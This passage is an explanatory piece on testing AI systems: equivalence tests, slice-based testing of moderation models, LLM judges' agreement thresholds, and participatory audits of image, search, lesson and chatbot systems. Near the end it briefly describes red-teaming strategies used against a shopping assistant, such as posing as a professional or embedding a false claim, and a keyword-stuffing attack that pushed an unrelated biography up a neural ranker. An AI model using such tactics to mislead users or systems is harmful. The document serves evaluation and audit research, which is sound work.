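An equivalence test is a better basis for claiming equal treatment. The evaluator first decides how large a difference would be acceptable, such as 5 percentage points either way. The test passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the example of two slices with 122 comments each, if the model flagged exactly half of each slice, the interval would run from about −10 to +10 points, so the test would fail. Even with identical results, the test would need about 540 comments per slice to pass. Comparing results on the same comments before and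 after an edit usually takes fewer comments, because each comment is compared with itself.

A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to accept. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports a gap of 0.039 between groups, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.046. This interval excludes zero but lies within a margin of 0.05.

The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether an AI system's error rate changed how much applicants valued five safeguards, such as a right to appeal. Four of the five safeguards passed with the planned margin of 0.05, but only two passed with 0.03.

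If a slice is too small for either kind of test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the result unresolved and reporting the smallest difference the test could have detected. It also suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how people act on its decisions.

### What thirteen Reddit users found

Suresh and colleagues tested MIT Kaleidoscope with ten Reddit users and three moderators, who all spent at least five hours a week on the site. Each session lasted about an hour, including a 15-minute introduction. Participants worked with comments from a forum they knew and imagined that the forum was considering an automated moderation model.

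The default model, Detoxify, was trained on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Participants could also try a model from TweetNLP, which was trained on tweets rated for offensiveness. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The study is more useful as evidence of how people test a model.

Participants took 3 to 12 minutes to build a slice, and the slices averaged 122 comments. They included "colorism", "covert racism", "self-promotion" and "civil discussion about race". People usually began with an obvious search term and found others in the comments the tool retrieved. One participant, who was collecting attacks on liberals, searched for "liberal" and came across "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", often used as an insult). She searched for that next, and later for "snowflake". Other participants discovered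 the spelling "p1rate bay" and the acronym "BLM".

Reading the comments also led participants to split their concepts into narrower ones. One set out to build a slice for racism, then separated openly offensive comments from long arguments that disguised racist views. Another separated self-promotion from general spam. These distinctions matter because a model may detect one kind and miss the other.

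The clearest difference between slices came from a participant who tested the model for r/movies. It flagged 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy. As with political comments, the model probably missed these because a polite link to a pirated film isn't toxic. The participant doubted that the model would suit r/movies, but thought it might help another forum he moderated, where most removed comments were silly arguments or insults.

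A much lower score than 98% could still be welcome. A moderator of r/TIFU, where people tell stories about their own mistakes, built a slice of 85 comments accusing others of making up their stories. The forum usually removes such comments. The model flagged about 63% of the 85 (the paper also gives 65%, a difference of one or two comments). The moderator was excited because they compared the model with the forum's existing moderation and thought the model would catch comments that people missed.

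That comparison was only an impression. The data included which comments moderators had removed, but Suresh and colleagues don't report how many of the 85 were among them. The score also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 1% of a forum's comments are accusations of this kind, and the model flags 65% of them and 10% of everything else. In 10,000 comments, it would flag 65 accusations and 990 other comments, so moderators would check about 15 false alarms for every accusation it caught. A second output test, on a slice of harmless comments, would have shown whether this was a problem.

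Participants also read the individual comments behind a score. Some became more comfortable with a model when they saw that it had caught the worst violations and missed milder ones. Others lost confidence because its decisions looked random or seemed to depend on unimportant features.

### Two tests with different answers

Only four of the thirteen participants tried invariance or directional tests, but their results were some of the most revealing. One participant added "thanks for reading" to a slice of coded white supremacist comments. This lowered Detoxify's average probability by 21% but didn't change TweetNLP's. Another added "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments, which raised the average probability by 26.2% for Detoxify and 52.4% for TweetNLP. (These figures are probably percentage points, because the tool displays differences in average probability.) The rest of each comment stayed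 the same, so the added words must have caused the changes.

A third participant compared attacks on gay people with attacks on trans people. The model was 25.3% less likely to flag the transphobic slice. The participant then replaced "gay" with "trans" throughout the homophobic slice, and the output did not change significantly.

These results are compatible. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attack take different forms on the forum, and that swapping one word does not capture the difference. The model may, for instance, detect more of the slurs in the homophobic comments. The participant was glad that the swap made little difference but still had reservations about using the model, because the comparison of real comments was closer to the comments it would have to classify.

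However, the swap doesn't prove that the words "gay" and "trans" have no effect. It changes only comments that contain "gay", and the unchanged comments dilute the average. If a third of the slice contained the word and the swap lowered those comments' probability by 15 points, the average would fall by only 5. A fairer test would use only the comments the swap changes. The gap between the slices could also partly reflect how the participant built them, for example if the transphobic slice contained more borderline comments.

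The search returned off-topic comments when participants wanted slices about subjects that were rare in the data, such as China or celebrity news. Suresh and colleagues suggest borrowing comments from another forum in such cases, but the test would then no longer reflect how people write on the original forum.

Participants also found some comments hard to judge without the conversation around them. The tool left out this context because the models didn't receive it either. This makes the test fair, but a comment that looks harmless alone may break the rules as a reply.

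The study had no comparison group, and Suresh and colleagues did not measure whether participants' decisions improved. It shows that people who know a forum can find problems that matter to them in under an hour, but it does not show how many they miss.

### Newer models and written rules

Many newer moderation systems use language models that receive the rules in their instructions. In principle, a community could change the model's behaviour by rewriting the rules. Chance and Chang (2026) tested this in *Policy Over Purpose* with slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, which can express pride or hatred depending on who uses them and how.

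They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The audit covered eight systems, mostly from 2024, and measured agreement with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is how often two sets of labels agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.4. A kappa of 0 means the labels agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

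Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Nearly every system had a negative kappa on the n-word. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its developers designed it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions of the six systems that accept such changes. F1 rose for four and fell for two. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma gained the most, rising from 0.45 to 0.64 after they added to its instructions that reclaimed language is allowed. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, which also makes the model more likely to miss real abuse. A community that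 rewrites its rules should test the model on both kinds of post before and after the change.

Moderators may not agree on what the rules require. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits. In about one case in seven, moderators (people or bots) made conflicting decisions. Most of these conflicts were corrections of bots. For example, one filter for transgender topics removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren".

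Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models each forum's name, description and rules, and asked them whether to remove a comment. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had a Macro F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51 on disputed cases. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove", the two possible answers. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model was barely better than chance on the disputed cases. The researchers treated the last moderator's decision as the right answer in those cases, though another moderator might have reversed it too.

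### Tests for an organisation's own chatbot

Organisations that build chatbots face a similar problem. A maths tutor should show its working, while an assistant for questions about company policy should give short answers based on the policy. General benchmarks rarely test for either. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) developed a tool for such cases, GovTech Kaleidoscope, which has no connection with the MIT tool. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, describe how it works:

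1. A team describes its application, including the intended users and the documents it should rely on.
2. The tool generates test questions from personas, which are profiles of imagined users with a background, a way of communicating and a reason for using the application. It also varies the language, the length and how unusual the question is.
3. The team chooses or writes rubrics, which are written criteria for judging a response.
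4. The application answers the questions, and people label a sample of the answers.
5. Up to three LLM judges score all the answers. The tool compares each judge with the human labels and lets it vote on the final scores only if its Macro F1 is above 0.5. If no judge qualifies, the tool gives no automatic score.

According to GovTech's *Defining Rubrics*, a rubric contains a description of a quality, two or more labels, and a note of which label is best. For verbosity, the labels might be "concise" and "verbose", with "concise" as the best. In MIT Kaleidoscope's terms, this is an output test, because the team specifies the result it wants and the score is the share of answers that achieve it.

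To measure accuracy, the tool splits an answer into claims and has a judge check each one against the organisation's documents. If any claim is unsupported, the tool marks the whole answer inaccurate. This holds the application to a strict standard, but it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer consisting of ten true claims has a 40% chance of failing.

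Teams can create programmatic slices by filtering the results by persona or type of question, but these slices may be very small. By default, 5% of questions are both unusual and impossible to answer from the documents. A set of 50 questions would include only two or three of these, too few to show whether the application handles them well.

The quality of the personas also depends on the information used to create them. The tool can generate them from the team's description of its application, so the tests may leave out kinds of users the team has overlooked.

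### The pilot

Four teams tried GovTech Kaleidoscope for three weeks on a finance claims bot, a human resources bot, a procurement bot and a general staff assistant. Eight people took part, and six completed a questionnaire. Five of the six said the tool helped them evaluate their application more efficiently, and all six said they considered the judges' reliability scores when interpreting results.

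The teams generated about 180 test questions and reviewed about 40 answers by hand, an average of ten per application. Tan and colleagues did not compare the tool with manual evaluation or check whether its scores were correct. The pilot therefore shows that people found the tool useful, but not that it detected the applications' real failures.

It did reveal problems with the tests themselves. The first version generated as many unusual questions as typical ones, and users said this didn't reflect how people would use their applications. GovTech changed the default so that 80% of questions are typical. Some users wrote only brief descriptions or couldn't get the relevant documents, so the tool now searches the web for background. Most users also kept the single default judge rather than using a panel of judges who might disagree.

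### How well the judges matched people

Tan and colleagues tested different ways of setting up the judges on 108 question-and-answer pairs. The answers came from four chatbots: a driving tutor, a housing adviser, a career adviser and a guide to responsible AI. Two people independently labelled each answer on 14 qualities, such as empathy and clarity. The team compared each judge with each person separately and averaged the results.

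At first, one prompt asked a judge to score several qualities at once. The best kappa for each quality of tone and style ranged from 0.818 for bias to 0.174 for coherence. Rewriting the combined prompts over three rounds didn't help. The team then tried a separate prompt for each quality, written either by hand or by a language model that expanded a short rubric:

| Quality | New prompt written by | Best kappa, combined prompt | Best kappa, separate prompt |
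|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | People | 0.485 | 0.559 |
| Verbosity | People | 0.337 | 0.376 |
| Structure | Language model | 0.514 | 0.548 |
| Specificity | Language model | 0.366 | 0.336 |

These differences are too small to show that separate prompts are better. With 108 pairs, the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.08. Each figure is also the best of several combinations of model and prompt, chosen and scored on the same pairs, so the judges would probably do worse on new answers. Tan and colleagues present the experiments as a guide to design decisions rather than as a benchmark.

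For specificity, the two people agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.317), and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A better judge can't fix this, because the team would first need to rewrite the rubric so that people apply it the same way.

F1 made some of the judges look better than they were. The best verbosity judge had an F1 of 0.810 for the label "verbose". But its other scores imply that people called about 65% of the answers verbose, so a judge that labelled every answer "verbose" would have an F1 of 0.79.

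### Is the threshold strict enough?

Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by using Macro F1 for the threshold instead of F1 on one label. Suppose 16 of 20 answers are accurate and a judge labels all 20 accurate. The judge is right 80% of the time and its F1 for "accurate" is 0.89, but its F1 for "inaccurate" is 0. Its Macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.44, so the tool excludes it.

The threshold does much less to exclude judges that guess. *MoVa* (2025) shows that if a judge guesses a label as often as it really occurs, its expected F1 for that label equals the label's share of the data. If 80% of answers are accurate, the judge would score 0.8 on one label and 0.2 on the other, for a Macro F1 of 0.5. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that with *n* labels, guessing can achieve a Macro F1 of at most 1/*n* on a large dataset. With two labels, guessing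 can therefore reach 0.5, which is GovTech's threshold. With four labels, it can reach only 0.25, so the same threshold is more demanding.

The small number of human labels adds to the problem. GovTech's *Scoring and Validation* recommends starting with 50 questions and labelling 10 to 20 of the answers. Suppose a team labels 20 answers, half of them good and half bad. A judge that decided by tossing a coin would have a 41% chance of scoring above 0.5, and with three such judges, the chance that at least one passes would be about 80%. Labelling more answers would hardly help while the threshold stays at 0.5, because with 100 labels a coin-tossing judge would still pass 46% of the time. Real judges are usually better than this, but passing the threshold isn't enough to show that a particular judge is.

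The human labels may also be biased towards the judge's, because the tool shows reviewers the judge's label before they choose their own. To discourage reviewers from just accepting it, Tan and colleagues make them select a label instead of clicking "approve". Some will probably still accept a doubtful label, which would make the judge seem more reliable than it is. Hiding the judge's label until the reviewer has chosen would prevent this, though labelling would take longer.

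Other researchers set much higher standards. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 and considers a judge below 0.41 not worth using. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like only if its kappa is close to the average among people, which was 0.801 in that study. The lowest kappa that passed was 0.781. With two labels, if the judge uses each label as often as people do, Macro F1 is (1 + κ)/2, so the standards can be compared:

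| Standard | Kappa | Equivalent Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GovTech Kaleidoscope's threshold | 0 | 0.50 |
| Arawjo, minimum for a judge to be worth using | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Arawjo, recommended minimum | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| *Judge's Verdict*, lowest kappa that passed | 0.78 | 0.89 |

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore too low for a rubric with two labels. Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local quality check, not proof that a judge is correct, and teams can change it. Raising it to about 0.8 would exclude many judges, including the best judges of empathy, structure, verbosity and specificity in GovTech's experiments. People would then have to score those qualities themselves or improve the rubrics. A team might accept a lower threshold for verbosity than for accuracy, since a long-winded answer usually does less harm than a false one.

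Even a strict threshold would not make comparisons between slices reliable. In Arawjo's example, a panel of six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. The panel had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters, and its scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002). The human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had been too generous on one topic and slightly too harsh on another. Correcting their scores with 30 human labels per topic, using prediction-powered inference, removed the false finding. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that a model labelling online comments can have a kappa of 0.9 and still be wrong about how toxicity changes as a conversation gets deeper.

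GovTech Kaleidoscope calculates one reliability score for each judge on each rubric, so it could miss a judge that is too generous to one persona. To compare personas, a team would need human labels for each of them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per group, so five personas would need 150 labels instead of the 10 to 20 that GovTech suggests. Few teams will do that after every small change to a chatbot, and Tan and colleagues expect that some will skip the human labels when they test often.

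## How affected communities find harms that developers miss

GovTech Kaleidoscope's personas may leave out users whom a team has overlooked, but those users can test a system themselves. In a participatory audit, the people a system affects study its behaviour and judge it by their own standards. The Reddit users who tried MIT Kaleidoscope did something similar with moderation models, which only decide whether to flag a comment. Systems that write lessons, draw pictures or rank web pages can cause harms that are harder to list in advance. Their outputs may mislead or offend people even when developers would see no error in them.

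### From a concern to a report

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, divide an audit into six activities:

1. Explore: a person tries a prompt, often one that reflects their own background.
2. Inspect: they look at the outputs, usually beside those for a slightly different prompt.
3. Reflect: they ask whether the outputs could harm anyone, and whom.
4. Report: they describe the problem on a form.
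5. Discuss: other auditors add evidence, disagree or suggest remedies.
6. Verify: other people check whether they can follow the report.

The team built a website, also called WeAudit, that supports these activities for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from descriptions. A student from Pakistan used it to generate pictures of "Pakistani people" and saw nothing wrong until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people". The pictures of Pakistanis were clearly of lower quality, and the student reported this as unfair.

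The form asks what the person saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like with the problem fixed. Developers may never adopt the suggested fix, but it often shows what the person objected to. People need this help because they can't always explain the problems they notice. In an earlier trial, a participant noticed that the "poor people" in a set of pictures all dressed in the same style, but couldn't explain why that was a problem.

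In the main study, 45 students used the site for 40 minutes and could continue the discussion online for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports and tried about five sets of prompts for each one. Students compared prompts in 74% of the reports. This figure doesn't show how much comparing helped, because the site encouraged it and no group worked without it.

The examples on the site also influenced what people looked for. One student reported a problem with "unprofessional head-shots" right after viewing an example about "unprofessional hairstyles". The site showed which topics other auditors had neglected, which led another student to search for harms to disabled people. Even so, race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags that named an affected group.

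For the last step, 84 crowdworkers read the reports. On average, about 80% of a report's readers said they understood why its author found the pictures harmful. This tests whether the report is clear, not whether the problem recurs. Stable Diffusion produces different pictures each time, so a difference between two small sets could be chance. The student's report remains a failure hypothesis until an evaluator checks it, for example by generating a few hundred pictures from each prompt and asking people to rate their quality without seeing the prompts.

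Crowdworkers can also dismiss a good report by majority vote. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports came from groups with few members among the crowdworkers.

### What developers could do with the reports

Deng and colleagues showed the results to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry. All ten thought the reports would help them understand and reduce harms. Many companies ask users only which of two outputs they prefer, while these reports describe what is wrong and for whom. People writing reports could tick a box if the report concerned their own identity. One practitioner said this would help a team decide how much weight to give a report without collecting more personal data.

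Several practitioners would prioritise problems that surprised other auditors, since those might also attract public attention. Deng and colleagues point out that this may serve a company's reputation more than the people harmed. The practitioners also wanted help summarising large numbers of reports, and some wanted severity ratings. Dozens of reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the form had no question about how someone would use the pictures. The use matters because a portrait that is harmless in a private sketch could do harm in a recruitment advert.

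The reports looked useful to the practitioners, who were imagining how they would use them. The study doesn't show that the reports lead to fixes, because nobody changed a model in response to them.

### Three audits and what they measured

In Hawai'i, public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers use AI to prepare lessons. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators from two public elementary schools on the island of O'ahu. The participants described their own experiences with AI, discussed outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, and sketched tools for finding problems. They raised five kinds of concern:

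- **False information.** ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the hero Maui, one about finding the islands and the other about the sun.
- **Shallow references.** A maths problem for children in Honolulu was about picking pineapples. Participants said pineapples don't represent them and can be offensive, because of the fruit's association with colonisation.
- **A Western point of view.** One participant said that accounts of Hawaiian history gave the US government's perspective and left out Queen Liliuokalani's.
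- **Too little diversity.** Pictures of a classroom showed only children who looked Polynesian, although one participant estimated that 30% of the pupils at their school were white.
- **A culture stuck in the past.** A "modern classroom" looked like one from the 1980s, and a traditional method of fishing first appeared as an old-fashioned line drawing.

Zhao and colleagues grouped the comments into themes and did not measure how often these failures occur. They had chosen the pineapple problem before the workshops, with advice from local educators, so the participants didn't discover it there. But participants said pineapples often appeared in the AI outputs they got themselves.

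The workshops also showed that a general-purpose tool might check the wrong thing. Traditional stories and proverbs often have no single correct version to compare an output with. Some participants wanted to know who had written a source and who that person's teacher was, which an ordinary citation would not include.

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) audited search results with 21 people recruited on a university campus. In three workshops of two and a half hours each, participants searched a copy of English Wikipedia. They began with the query "famous doctor", first using BM25, which matches keywords, and then MonoT5, a neural network that reorders BM25's top 100 results by meaning.

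BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether the most relevant results come first. Participants also found MonoT5's results much more sensible, but noticed that the doctors were mostly European men. The relevance score does not measure this, because a list of relevant biographies can score 1 regardless of who is in it.

Participants also discussed wider harms, such as misinformation, political polarisation and the power of a few companies over what people find. Rezk and colleagues counted how often such themes came up, but not how often searches favoured men or Europeans. An evaluator could measure this fairly easily by running many similar queries and comparing the share of men in the top ten with their share in BM25's top 100 and among all the relevant biographies on Wikipedia. This would help show whether the imbalance came from MonoT5, from BM25 or from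 Wikipedia itself.

For the third audit, described in *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-minute session with 16 queer people at an AI conference. Four groups each spent 30 minutes working from a description of one type of system, without testing a system itself. They sorted possible harms into four categories: content (what a system produces or removes), conduct (what behaviour it enables), contact (which human connections it creates or breaks), and contract (the terms on which people use it).

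| Type of system | One harm that participants identified |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot for queer youth | Training on therapists' transcripts could lead it to treat being queer as an illness |
| Free chatbot funded by personal adverts | It could use what people tell it about coming out or a mental health crisis to sell to them |
| Filter for sexually explicit images | It could remove pictures of drag performers regardless of context |
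| Labelling of hateful content for training | Queer workers could face a constant stream of hatred aimed at people like them |

These harms are plausible, and Pranav and colleagues cite earlier research that supports many of them. But the session produced only hypotheses, because no one tried an input or measured a rate. Measuring a rate would require choosing a real product. For the image filter, an evaluator could compare removal rates for pictures of drag performers and pictures of other performers in equally revealing clothes.

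Data slices cannot capture some of the harms. A chatbot's unclear terms of service affect every conversation, and low pay for labelling work is not a property of the model's outputs. An evaluation limited to the model's inputs and outputs would miss both.

### Do communities find more than experts would?

None of the three audits can show whether affected communities find harms that developers miss. Pranav and colleagues say they did not compare their session with a non-participatory audit, so they can't show that it found harms a technical audit would miss. A fair comparison would give community members and professional auditors the same system and number of hours. Other people would then judge the findings without knowing who had made them, and count the real failures that only one group had found.

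The workshops in Hawai'i provide some evidence that local knowledge matters. The researchers showed participants a picture that misrepresented an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the object, so they could not spot the mistake. A native Hawaiian participant in another workshop rejected the picture and expected that many teachers new to the islands would use it without questioning it. A developer elsewhere would probably be no more likely than those teachers to notice the mistake.

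The search audit shows that ordinary users can miss problems too. Rezk and colleagues added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography. This exploited a weakness in MonoT5 and raised the biography from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants at first accepted the results, and questioned the biography only after the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think that MonoT5's good results earlier in the session had made people less critical. An expert who knew about this weakness could have searched for it directly, so it seems better to use expert and user audits together than to replace one with the other.

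Another objection is that the participants were few and had chosen to take part. Small numbers are less of a problem for finding a harm than for measuring it. If one in ten members of a community would notice a problem, a random group of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. But these groups weren't random. Teachers who oppose AI may have stayed away from the workshops in Hawai'i, and all 16 people in the queer-community audit had technical backgrounds in AI. Those 16 traced harms in all four systems to decisions made before training, but they may have agreed on this partly because their worksheet asked about each stage of development.

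Members of a community also disagree with each other. Most of the educators in Hawai'i found the pineapple problem offensive, but some saw no bias in it. They also disagreed about who should oversee an auditing tool. One workshop group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people with the closest ties to the culture, while letting others take part and recording the reasons for disagreements. Someone still has to decide who has the closest ties. The approach is sensible when the question is whether a story is told correctly, but it is harder to apply when people with equally close ties disagree about what is offensive.

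### Harms that build up over many conversations

When a chatbot remembers its users, an auditor with a new account may never see what a long-standing user sees. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing at the Interaction Level*, Cha (2026) argues that audits usually make three assumptions that fail for such systems: that evaluators can define harm without observing real use, that members of a group experience harm in the same way, and that harm stays the same over time.

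Suppose a chatbot learns a user's cultural background and recommends food from that culture. The user may welcome this at first and later find it reductive, even if the recommendations don't change. Another user from the same background may never mind. A test that sends one prompt and scores one answer would miss both the change in the first user's reaction and the difference between the two users. Cha's argument concerns ambiguous cases like this one, not slurs or open abuse, which most people agree are harmful.

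Cha doubts that the chatbot could solve the problem by learning each person's preferences more accurately. People whose views differ from the model's defaults would have to correct it more often, and they might see many harmful answers before it adapted. They might also have to reveal more about themselves, such as their religion or income, to get answers that others receive without disclosing anything. Cha would instead let users mark an answer as harmful when it appears and say why if they wish. They could also adopt, edit or reject descriptions written by others with similar experiences, so that no one has to explain everything from scratch.

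This position paper has no new data and acknowledges that harms which vary between people and over time are difficult to measure. Part of the problem can still be tested. With users' permission, an evaluator could send the same request with and without each user's stored history, then ask that user to judge both answers without knowing which is which. Repeating this every few months would show whether the answers or the judgements had changed. The evaluator would report the share of users who prefer the answer without their history, which is more informative here than the share of answers that fail. This test would not capture harm that comes from a series of answers, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

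### Dividing the work between people and AI

Participatory audits take a lot of time, and AI could do some of the work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 71 students who looked for failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first.

The AI suggested prompts based on 12 known strategies, such as claiming to be a professional or asking a question that contains a false claim. It also flagged possible failures in the conversation and drafted a report. The students chose which prompts to send, read the replies, decided when to stop and made the final judgement.

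| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a student's attempts judged successful | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of product tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The increase in success is large, but part of it may come from a change in how the students judged success. They decided whether their own attempts had succeeded, and when they had AI help, they saw the AI's opinion first. Park and colleagues suggest that experts could judge the conversations again without knowing which ones involved AI help.

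Many students seem to have accepted the AI's opinion without much thought. It flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students gave the same type of failure for 264 of those. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Yet they judged only 51 of the 310 attempts successful. They rated 133 attempts high or critical, including at least 82 that they did not judge successful.

In the survey, 24 students said the AI's suggested prompts gave them ideas they might not have had, but six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One began to write prompts in the AI's style. The students as a group had already covered every strategy and type of failure without help. The AI's help therefore led more students to try each known strategy, but did not add new ones.

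This matters for community audits because the most valuable prompts may be those that only a member of the community would think of. None of the 12 strategies depends on a community member's knowledge, and Park and colleagues did not measure how often students drew on their own experience. It would be safer to ask people for their own prompts before showing them any suggestions, and for their own verdicts before showing them the AI's. The AI could then save time by varying the wording of a person's prompt or grouping similar reports, while people would still decide what counts as harm.

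### From one maths problem to a measured slice

The pineapple problem can show how to turn a complaint into a measurement. No one has run the test described below, so its figures are invented.

The educators' comments answer the questions on WeAudit's form. The maths problem, which was about picking pineapples, represented Hawai'i by a symbol that some people associate with colonisation. A better problem would use something from the children's lives, such as *kalo* (taro). The evaluator then describes the slice ("A teacher asks for a maths word problem for children in Hawai'i") separately from the failure mode ("The problem uses a tourist or plantation image to stand for local life"). If the evaluator defined the slice as all problems that mention pineapples, nearly every problem in it might count as a failure, but the result wouldn't show how often teachers receive such problems.

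Teachers contribute examples of requests they have made, whether or not the answers were good. If there are too few, the evaluator creates more by varying the topic, school year and wording. Each request goes to the chatbot in a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory turned off.

Eight teachers, some Native Hawaiian and some new to the islands, separately label 40 trial answers and then discuss the ones on which they disagree. They consider whether a pineapple on a shopping list counts as a stereotype, whether a problem on plantation wages does when it accompanies a history lesson, and whether *kalo* would become a stereotype too if every problem featured it. The teachers write down a rule, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Where they still disagree, they mark the case as disputed instead of taking a vote, so that the majority doesn't erase the minority's view. They then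 finalize the rule and set the trial answers aside, because the measurement needs fresh data.

The teachers use the rule to label answers to 200 new requests, marking 50 as clear failures and 20 as disputed. The failure rate is 25% if the disputed answers count as passes and 35% if they count as failures. Sampling error widens the plausible range to about 20% to 42%. Labelling more answers would reduce the sampling error but not the disagreement.

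For comparison, the evaluator sends the same 200 requests with "Maine" in place of "Hawai'i". Teachers from Maine agree on a similar rule, perhaps with lobsters as an obvious case.

| Label | Hawai'i | Maine |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure | 50 (25%) | 16 (8%) |
| Disputed | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Acceptable | 130 (65%) | 174 (87%) |

The gap between Hawai'i and Maine is 17 percentage points when only clear failures count. It is smallest when the disputed answers count as failures for Maine but not for Hawai'i. Even then, the chatbot does worse for Hawai'i, with a failure rate of 25% compared with 13% for Maine, a gap of 12 points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 20).

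But the teachers in Maine may simply be more tolerant. To check, one person could count how often each state's best-known tourist symbols appear in the answers. This measure is cruder, but it applies the same standard to both states.

A school in Hawai'i deciding whether to use the chatbot mainly needs the failure rate, because its teachers would have to reject or rewrite roughly a quarter to a third of the problems. The developer also needs to compare that rate with the one for Maine. If Maine's were just as high, the problem would probably be how the chatbot adapts problems to any place, and adding material about Hawai'i might not fix it.

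The developer would also want to repeat the test after changing the model. One of the four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed asked for a way to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. But sharing the requests and labels is risky. Some of the educators in Hawai'i were already reluctant to put their teaching materials online because they feared misuse, and a developer could train the model on the test itself. The schools could instead keep the test set and run it on each new version, giving the developer only the rule, a few examples and the results, but they would need the time and money to maintain it.
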